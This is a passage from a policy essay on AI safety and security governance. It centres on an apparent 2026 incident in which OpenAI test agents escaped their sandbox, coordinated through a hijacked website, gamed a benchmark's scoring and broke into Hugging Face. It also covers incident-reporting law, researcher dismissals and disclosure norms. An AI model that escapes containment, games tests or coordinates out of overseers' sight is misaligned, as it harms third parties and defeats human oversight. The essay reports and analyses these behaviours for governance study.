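The other reply is that Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat everything a provider later builds from the same large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An unreleased version of a product already on sale could therefore fall under the Act. A research model probably would not if it had its own training run and no commercial model was built from that run.

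The Hugging Face case is easier because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, it had a duty to consider the model's role in the attack, regardless of the research model's status. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. They also report that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. No court has ruled on the question, but the Commission's questions about test environments suggest that it does not accept that testing is outside its authority.

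California's SB 53 has the opposite gap. It clearly covers a model used only inside the company, but it does not require a report on a break-in that hurts nobody. Combining the EU's list of incidents with California's coverage of internal use would close both gaps.

### Did the rules change companies?

The dates suggest that lawmakers copied the leading companies' practices more than they changed them. Anthropic published a policy with both deployment and security standards in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a framework in December. Google DeepMind's first framework appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. All three companies had a combined document before any of these laws applied. But before its AI summit in autumn 2023, the British government had asked leading companies, including these three, to publish policies on managing growing capabilities and securing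 model weights. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks came after that request and the White House pledge, and either may have encouraged them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

The Seoul pledge probably did lead other companies to write frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first in February 2025, within days of the Paris deadline, and Microsoft and Amazon linked theirs to the pledge. This is good evidence that the pledge led to new documents, but much weaker evidence that the companies' safety and security staff began to work together.

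The EU code seems to have had little effect on incident response at OpenAI before the summer of 2026. By signing it in 2025, OpenAI promised to have processes for tracking serious incidents, but a year later its staff still failed to connect the warnings about their own agents. The company began paging researchers and security engineers together after the attack on Hugging Face, and it attributes the change to that attack.

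Regulators may have added some pressure. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), and its enforcement powers began two days later. OpenAI published its new procedures on 26 August, the same day news of the EU's information requests appeared. Without OpenAI's internal records, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the incident from that of possible enforcement.

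Public evidence also cannot show whether these rules made any company's weights safer. Comparing Meta, which did not sign the EU code, with the companies that did would not settle the question, because Meta is bound by the same Act and none of these companies publishes enough about its defences.

The laws have made some existing promises harder to abandon. A company can still rewrite its framework, but in California it risks a penalty if it doesn't follow the version in force. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request could reflect a real change of mind, commercial self-interest, or both.

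## Confidentiality and the disclosure of safety problems

Security staff keep secrets partly by limiting who knows them, because an engineer who has never seen a model's design cannot leak it. But safety depends on information reaching people who can act on it. A researcher who sees a model misbehave must be able to tell someone with the power to stop the test, and outsiders cannot check a developer's claims without seeing some of the evidence. A useful warning to an outside expert can therefore breach the developer's confidentiality policy.

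In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted access to its most valuable work, partly because it feared that Chinese competitors were copying its models. While OpenAI was developing o1, an earlier model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had access to it. One person told the newspaper that employees knew either everything or nothing. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no network connection and used fingerprint scanners to control entry to certain rooms.

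Secrecy rules make theft harder, but they also make dangers harder to recognise. Nothing published suggests that such rules kept the leaders of OpenAI's July 2026 security response from learning about the agents' message board. But the more a company restricts who knows what, the more often one employee will notice something odd and a colleague who could have explained it will never hear of it.

### The October 2026 dismissals

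On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it added that they had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link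 to METR. In these statements, OpenAI did not identify the information or the rule that each person had broken.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a more detailed account from the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article in The Information about Astra's design, which was said to improve performance while leaving less of the model's reasoning visible to people. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It was a tense time for the company's security staff because police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging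 a room where executives met.

The company found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). This is weak evidence of a leak, because many people use the setting for ordinary privacy. The setting may also have deleted the record that could have cleared the researchers.

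The three answered in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They denied being the source of the article and said the article had damaged their work, which included persuading companies to limit designs whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Balesni was discussing such limits with other companies. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni checked with managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.

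Wang says OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If her account is accurate, "mishandled sensitive information" covers at least two very different kinds of event, since hers did not involve outside researchers.

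The public does not know what the messages or documents contained. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, but Balesni's account implies that he shared edited documents. He and OpenAI may therefore agree about what he did but disagree about whether the remaining text was confidential.

The researchers also dispute OpenAI's claim that its policies are clear. They say the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". Outsiders cannot judge whether anyone broke a policy without knowing what it said. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing the rules that applied at the time. Publishing a rule about who may talk to an outside investigator need not reveal anything about a model.

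OpenAI has ordinary reasons not to discuss individual employees in public, and it can't publish the design details it is trying to protect. But even if it was right about every violation, its other researchers need to know what to avoid. If they have to guess, their safest course is to stop talking to outsiders.

Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also wanted the company to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for the answers.

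### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak once before, in April 2024. By his account, which the newsletter thezvi goes through in *OpenAI #8*, he had only sent a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He says that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

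He had also written a memo warning board members that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies. He says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, but he also wanted outside comment on his ideas, so the conflict over confidentiality is not simply between safety staff who want openness and security staff who want secrecy. As in the later cases, most of what the public knows about the shared material comes from the person who lost their job. Two disputed episodes are not enough to show that OpenAI punishes people for raising concerns, but they give its employees a reason to be careful.

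### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident tested how much outsiders can learn with a company's permission. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, though OpenAI had planned for two. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they questioned how it had put the data together and pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

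OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. This left out the earlier message boards in training and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

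METR was free to describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. METR could read about 1,300 transcripts, but it could not rerun the main model with one detail changed, something AISI did with Mythos 5. The transcripts were so long that METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable".

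Critics can make a strong case that the investigation was not independent, since OpenAI chose the investigators, the period they examined and what the public could read. Representative Casar's office said he told the company that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" and that it had failed to release the logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar noted that METR had left open whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. He also asked what had happened to the credentials and data the models took.

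METR acknowledged that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that relies on companies to invite it back is in a weaker position than an official one. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, decides for itself what to ask about a plane crash and can demand the evidence.

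These limits mainly affect what METR left out. Its account of the agents' behaviour was unfavourable to OpenAI and corrected the company's first explanation of the motive. METR also stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. OpenAI therefore could not easily remove an important detail without readers knowing that something was missing. Other reviewers should ask for the right to say whether important material was removed, because this does not require the company to reveal any secrets.

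### What an attacker could use

A company can often give a reviewer what they need without giving an attacker anything useful. The table separates what a reviewer needs from what would help an attacker, for the kinds of information involved in these disputes.

| Information | Value to an attacker or competitor | Value to a safety reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and keys | Immediate access until someone cancels them | Almost none, beyond how they leaked and whether they still work |
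| An unrepaired flaw in a sandbox | A way into the company's systems | The type of flaw and when staff found it; exact steps only to test the repair |
| A model's raw reasoning | Text for training a competing model | Evidence of why the model acted as it did |
| A model's internal design | Months of research saved | Evidence of whether people can still follow its reasoning |
| The misbehaviour a monitor misses | A guide to avoiding the monitor | Evidence of how far to rely on it |
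| When staff learned of a problem, and who let the test continue | Very little | Evidence of whether the company acts on warnings |

Developers can withhold passwords because reviewers don't need them, and can disclose staff decisions because publishing them hardly helps an attacker. OpenAI published some of this history but kept its own handling of the incident outside METR's investigation. Security is a poor justification for that exclusion, although protecting employees from public blame may be a better one.

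Disclosure is much harder for a model's design. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight of its agents. The terms appear to describe designs in which a model repeats more of its computation internally before writing anything, so less of its reasoning appears as text. Competitors would like to know how OpenAI made this work, but reviewers need to know how much of the reasoning is now hidden. Anyone negotiating a limit on such designs needs to know this too, since companies cannot agree to avoid a design unless someone describes it.

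A developer can publish test results in place of some design details. OpenAI could plant misbehaviour in a set of transcripts, measure how much of it a monitor catches before and after a design change, and publish both figures. Outsiders could then see that monitoring had become worse without learning how to build the model. They still would not know whether the next version was likely to be worse still, and a vetted reviewer would need to see the design to judge that.

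Published details may also reach the models. The agents in the July tests consulted the public paper about ExploitGym to work out how the test scored them. A developer that publishes a detailed description of its monitor should expect future agents to read it.

### Reviewers and delayed publication

On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The dismissed researchers want the company to keep that promise, but fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals as a reason to withdraw it. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

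This kind of access would solve several of METR's problems, but each reviewer would become another insider who could leak secrets or be targeted by spies. OpenAI would have to check reviewers' backgrounds, limit what they could open and record what they did. Such checks take time and favour people the company already trusts. To protect the reviewers' independence, the contract should let them choose their own questions and say publicly when the company refuses to answer.

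Staff who work with reviewers also need an approved way to talk to them. A channel that keeps records would let a company look for leaks without inspecting personal phones, and would let employees prove what they had said. But employees would be unwise to use it to complain about a manager who can read the records, so they also need another channel.

A company can also publish its findings late. OpenAI's technical report appeared more than six weeks after the attack. The delay gave the company time to repair flaws and cancel credentials, but other developers might have been running similar tests in the meantime without knowing what had gone wrong. If nobody sets a publication date, a delayed report may never appear. Blumenthal's office asked why OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents used outside websites to coordinate, after independent researchers suggested that the company knew by June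 that a German website had been hijacked. Legally required reports only partly solve this problem, because many incidents fall below the reporting thresholds.

Long delays may also lead staff to leave. When Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he cited constraints on publishing as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

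### Protected warnings

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI has had an anonymous "integrity hotline" since at least June 2024. A hotline can alert the people in charge to a problem, but it does little if they already know and have decided to carry on. Casar's October letter, citing the *New York Times*, describes two employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The warning had already reached people with the power to act, so staff needed a way to take it to someone above them.

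In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked companies to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The proposal would give more people access to secrets, and those people would become targets themselves. A thief who sells a design could also claim to have been warning the public, so somebody would have to judge whether a disclosure revealed more than the warning required.

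Laws that protect whistleblowers usually cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. In 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Whistleblower Network News. Senator Schatz's office published a letter asking the company to describe its policies against retaliation and say who oversaw its reporting channels.

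California's SB 53 goes further than most whistleblower laws. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

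An outside research group is not on that list, so the provision would not protect an employee who gave a secret to someone like Greenblatt. The restriction is defensible, because otherwise any employee could decide alone which strangers to trust with a model's design. But it means the attorney general's office must assess warnings about technical matters such as recurrent depth. Without technical staff or vetted advisers, the office may be unable to tell whether a lawful warning is serious.

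### Borrowing from vulnerability disclosure

Computer security has a well-tested compromise between secrecy and publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then gives the maker time to issue a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for this. If the maker issues a fix in that time, the team allows another 30 days for users to install it. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring it. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who follow the procedure.

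AI developers could adopt much of this. They could name a contact for reports about model behaviour, agree on a deadline and promise not to punish anyone who follows the rules, including their own staff. If a fault affects several companies' models, a neutral body could coordinate the warnings. The existing procedure already works for ordinary software flaws, such as those the agents used to get out of their sandbox.

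A model's bad habits are another matter, because a developer may have no quick repair. Retraining can take months, and it may teach the model to behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that an attacker independently discovers a way to exploit the fault. The chance that someone finds it within three months is

$$1-0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

Over 18 months, the chance that the secret gets out rises to about 60 per cent. A long delay therefore leaves users unwarned while that risk grows. Publishing the full method after 90 days would be worse if it gave every attacker a working technique against a model that nobody could repair. If the model's weights are public, a repair would not reach existing copies.

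At the deadline, the finder could instead announce that the fault exists, how severe it is and what precautions to take, such as not giving an agent important credentials. Only vetted reviewers and other developers would learn how to exploit it. But users would have to trust a claim they could not check, and a skilled attacker might work out the method from the warning.

The comparison with software flaws also fails in a way that favours earlier disclosure. An unknown software flaw usually does no harm until an attacker finds it, but an agent that ignores limits can do damage without any attacker. Keeping that tendency secret does not prevent the damage, and customers who don't know about it may give the agent more access than they otherwise would.

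## What a security view of safety leaves out

An agent that breaks into another company's servers violates a restriction someone set, but a model can also hurt people while doing what its developer allows, for example by telling a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine. Some critics fear that companies that merge safety with security will keep the parts of safety that resemble security and neglect harms like this one.

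### The conscience fallacy

Singhal makes the most detailed case, in the November 2026 paper *The Conscience Fallacy*. The paper starts from the familiar definitions, in which society sets the standard for safety and a system's owner sets it for security. Safety is also a property of a whole system, including its users, whereas a security measure often protects a single component.

Singhal then compares frontier safety frameworks with these definitions. Under these frameworks, the developer chooses which dangers to track, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It mostly measures the model's abilities and how tightly the company contains them. Meta, for instance, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what those levels are. Singhal concludes that the frameworks are security mechanisms presented as safety,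 and that laws requiring companies to follow them reinforce the problem.

The paper illustrates the difference with a gun, which is secure in a locked cabinet that only its owner can open. Safety means that people in a society don't shoot each other, and that takes laws, training and customs as well as locks.

The "conscience" of the title is the judgement that people train into a model by writing its training data, ranking its answers and drafting its guiding principles. The fallacy is to believe that a system is safe because its most visible component, the model, has a conscience. A model can refuse a request it recognises as dangerous, but it cannot independently check what a user intends or find out what happens to its answer.

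Part of the conclusion follows from the premises. A developer that meets its own standard has not proved that the public would accept the remaining risk. Singhal anticipates the objection that frameworks already assess this risk and assign responsibility for it, and answers that the developer is still deciding a question that society should decide.

Frontier frameworks are more accurately described as safety measures than as security measures, although nobody independent has shown them to be sufficient. They use security methods, but they exist to prevent injury to outsiders. A hospital's own hand-washing rules and a carmaker's own brake specification are safety measures for the same reason, even though neither proves that the hospital or the car is safe. Singhal comes close to this position by accepting that safeguards on the model are necessary and limiting the claim to definitions, which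 leaves open how well the safeguards work.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, put more weight on who decides which risks are acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who held that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to choose which to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that society has made no comparable decision about AI, so developers and AI safety organisations have set their own thresholds. Their main concern is military AI, but the point applies equally to chatbots.

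### Harms with no attacker

The table applies the objection to three harms that need no attacker.

| Harm | Does it cross a boundary? | How could a developer find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | No, if the developer allows health questions | Check what patients do with the answers and what happens to them |
| Emotional dependence | No, because the product permits frequent use | Follow heavy users for months |
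| Discrimination | Perhaps a legal one, but no technical one | Compare error rates between groups |

Suppose a model has a billion users and its medical advice kills one in ten million of them each year. Those 100 deaths would happen one at a time in different places, so they would not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. For each user, the risk is a thousand times lower than Starr's limit, and the same model may save many more people than it kills. Society might reasonably accept that risk, but someone has to count the deaths and the benefits first, and protecting the weights doesn't help with the counting.

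The UK AI Security Institute has studied emotional dependence on AI. In its survey of 2,028 people representative of the UK population, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. The institute also examined a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, which offers AI companions. During one outage, people posted at more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post during an outage are not typical users, so the posts show that some users depend on the product, but not how many. A security engineer would treat the outage as a failure of availability and restore the service, but that would not address the dependence, which developed while the service was working normally.

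Discrimination is hard to find with a security tester's usual method, which is to look for one input that causes a failure. Suppose that a model gives bad advice to 4 per cent of patients in one group and 6 per cent in another. Each bad answer looks like an ordinary mistake. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance, a tester would need about this many cases from each group:

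$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.04\times0.96+0.06\times0.94)}{(0.06-0.04)^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

Safeguards can discriminate. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites several papers reporting that filters for toxic language and hate speech harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer that judges a filter only by how many attacks it stops could tighten the filter and make this harm worse.

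A company could therefore meet every security requirement and still be unsafe. It could prevent the theft of its weights, block every jailbreak and keep every agent in its sandbox while patients still received the wrong dose. If the company added "no harmful advice" to its security policy, each harmful answer would be a breach under Bishop's broad definition. But its security staff would still need doctors and evidence about patients to determine which answers were harmful.

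Developers can include such harms in their frameworks. Most frameworks contain no threshold for discrimination, but Silva notes two exceptions. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

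On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

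Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition. He kept dangers "from the models themselves" in the institute's remit. On the same day, he told Parliament that the new name matched what the team's priorities had always been. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Either the institute had never given bias the attention Sunak promised, or it was now dropping it.

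Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, worried instead that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve AI for defence before it was ready. She wanted evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships.

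The UK AI Security Institute's later work supports the critics on bias, but it still covers more than attacks. Its paper *Navigating the uncharted* lists the four priorities its Societal Resilience Team chose: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. Only fraud and crime necessarily involves someone who means harm, and discrimination is not on the list.

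Alignment research continued too. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million and was funding 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The second topic is ordinary alignment research described in security language. The government had planned another round for that summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute expects to offer other grants.

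The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would oppose what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition.

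The word "demonstrable" may exclude more than the word "security" does. In June 2025, nobody could have pointed to a case of a developer's own models breaking into another company, but a year later it had happened. Testing for national security continued, however, and the government's joint taskforce for it had kept expanding under the new centre as of May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

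### The case for security methods

Security staff have habits that safety work needs. They assume someone will try to defeat a safeguard, build several layers in case one fails, and rehearse what to do after a failure. In 2026, OpenAI's staff had several warnings about their agents but no working procedure for combining those warnings, a problem that more research on fairness would not have fixed.

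Security methods can also help with harms that have no attacker. A hospital can ask doctors to try to provoke dangerous advice from a model before patients use it, and a developer can page someone when reports of self-harm rise. These methods are less useful when harm builds up slowly, because there may be no moment when an alarm should sound.

Other industries have found ways to combine the two fields without reducing one to the other. Singhal cites an approach by the engineers William Young and Nancy Leveson that starts with unacceptable losses and works back to the controls that would prevent them. A developer that started with "patients die after following our advice" would look for causes in the model, the instructions and the way people use the product, while a developer that started with the model's boundary might never consider those deaths. Qi and colleagues want developers to pursue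 safety and security together, but they also count biased and misleading answers as safety problems, so their proposal does not require anyone to ignore such harms.

Defenders of the frameworks can argue that the worst harms should come first. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the same as the medical advice in the earlier example. But a company can correct bad advice after the first deaths, and it may not get a second chance with an engineered disease. This is a good reason to give catastrophes extra weight, but not to ignore other deaths, particularly when they are already happening and easier to prevent.

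In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a terrorist attack or a biased decision. Funders and governments could then compare efforts on their merits instead of excluding some because of their subject. A safety team would still have to decide what to work on next, and under so broad a definition it would have to justify its choice.

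Defenders can also say that a framework for catastrophic risk was never meant to be a company's whole safety programme. Different institutions may suit different harms. Someone injured by a product can sue, and the EU's revised product liability rules treat AI systems as products. No developer could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so governments have more reason to demand plans in advance.

Courts can address ordinary harms, but only when victims know what happened. The families suing Character.AI over alleged encouragement of self-harm could read the conversations, but a patient who gets worse advice from an AI system than someone else did can't compare the two answers. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk but not for ordinary harms, so outsiders have much less information for checking how developers handle ordinary harms.

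### Did attention move?

Security does not appear to have displaced research on other concerns. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics, which include most work on discrimination and privacy. But ethics papers kept a share of between 5 and 7 per cent, and their number grew from 318 to 1,213.

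Silva is more worried that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention a harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from Silva's definitions, which deliberately use the narrow meaning of safety found in company frameworks and place most research on social bias under ethics. Only 28 papers out of 2,182 covered deception, biological risk, tests of dangerous capabilities or the control of untrusted models, which counts against the view that catastrophic risks now dominate the research.

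There is better evidence of a shift inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers by five leading developers and six American universities up to March 2025. The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to bias. Only about 4 per cent of their papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6 per cent at the universities. None covered addiction to AI or relationships with it. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives as well as concern about existential risk, but their data cannot separate the two. The companies may also have done research they did not publish.

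Talking about catastrophe does not seem to make the public care less about present harms. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current problems, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the wider evidence and finds the claim that existential risk distracts people from present harms largely unsupported. However, a manager with a fixed budget can only give one team more money by giving another less.

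None of these studies counts staff or spending. Some people fear that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind moved staff from work on bias, health or dependence to work on security. This is plausible, but there appear to be no public figures showing whether they did.

### When "AI safety" becomes an excuse

Some security practitioners have the opposite worry, that the language of AI safety makes ordinary negligence sound like a scientific mystery. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the break-in a major failure of operational security and argues that OpenAI should have planned for an escape, as browser makers have long done.

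Whether the break-in is labelled a safety failure or a security failure affects who has to answer for it. OpenAI can point to an unsolved research problem if misalignment was the cause, but if the cause was a badly isolated shared service, somebody approved a poor design when better ones were available. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that the event was a failure of AI safety but argues that an organisation remains accountable for what its agents do.

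Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagree about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says the agent did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as it does not imply malice. Hobbhahn is right that attacking another company was not an acceptable way to finish the test. He also says a company building such a system has to be able to contain it, so he does not treat the model's behaviour as an excuse for its developer.

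Singhal thinks companies call too much of their security work safety, while Horatau thinks people treat a security failure as a story about AI, but both want to know what the humans did. Singhal's paper argues that to say a model went rogue is "to report a gap in human judgment as an act ...". It proposes that incident reports state who made the decisions as well as what the model did. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident does this only in part, since it dates the warnings but does not identify the team that noticed the first ones.
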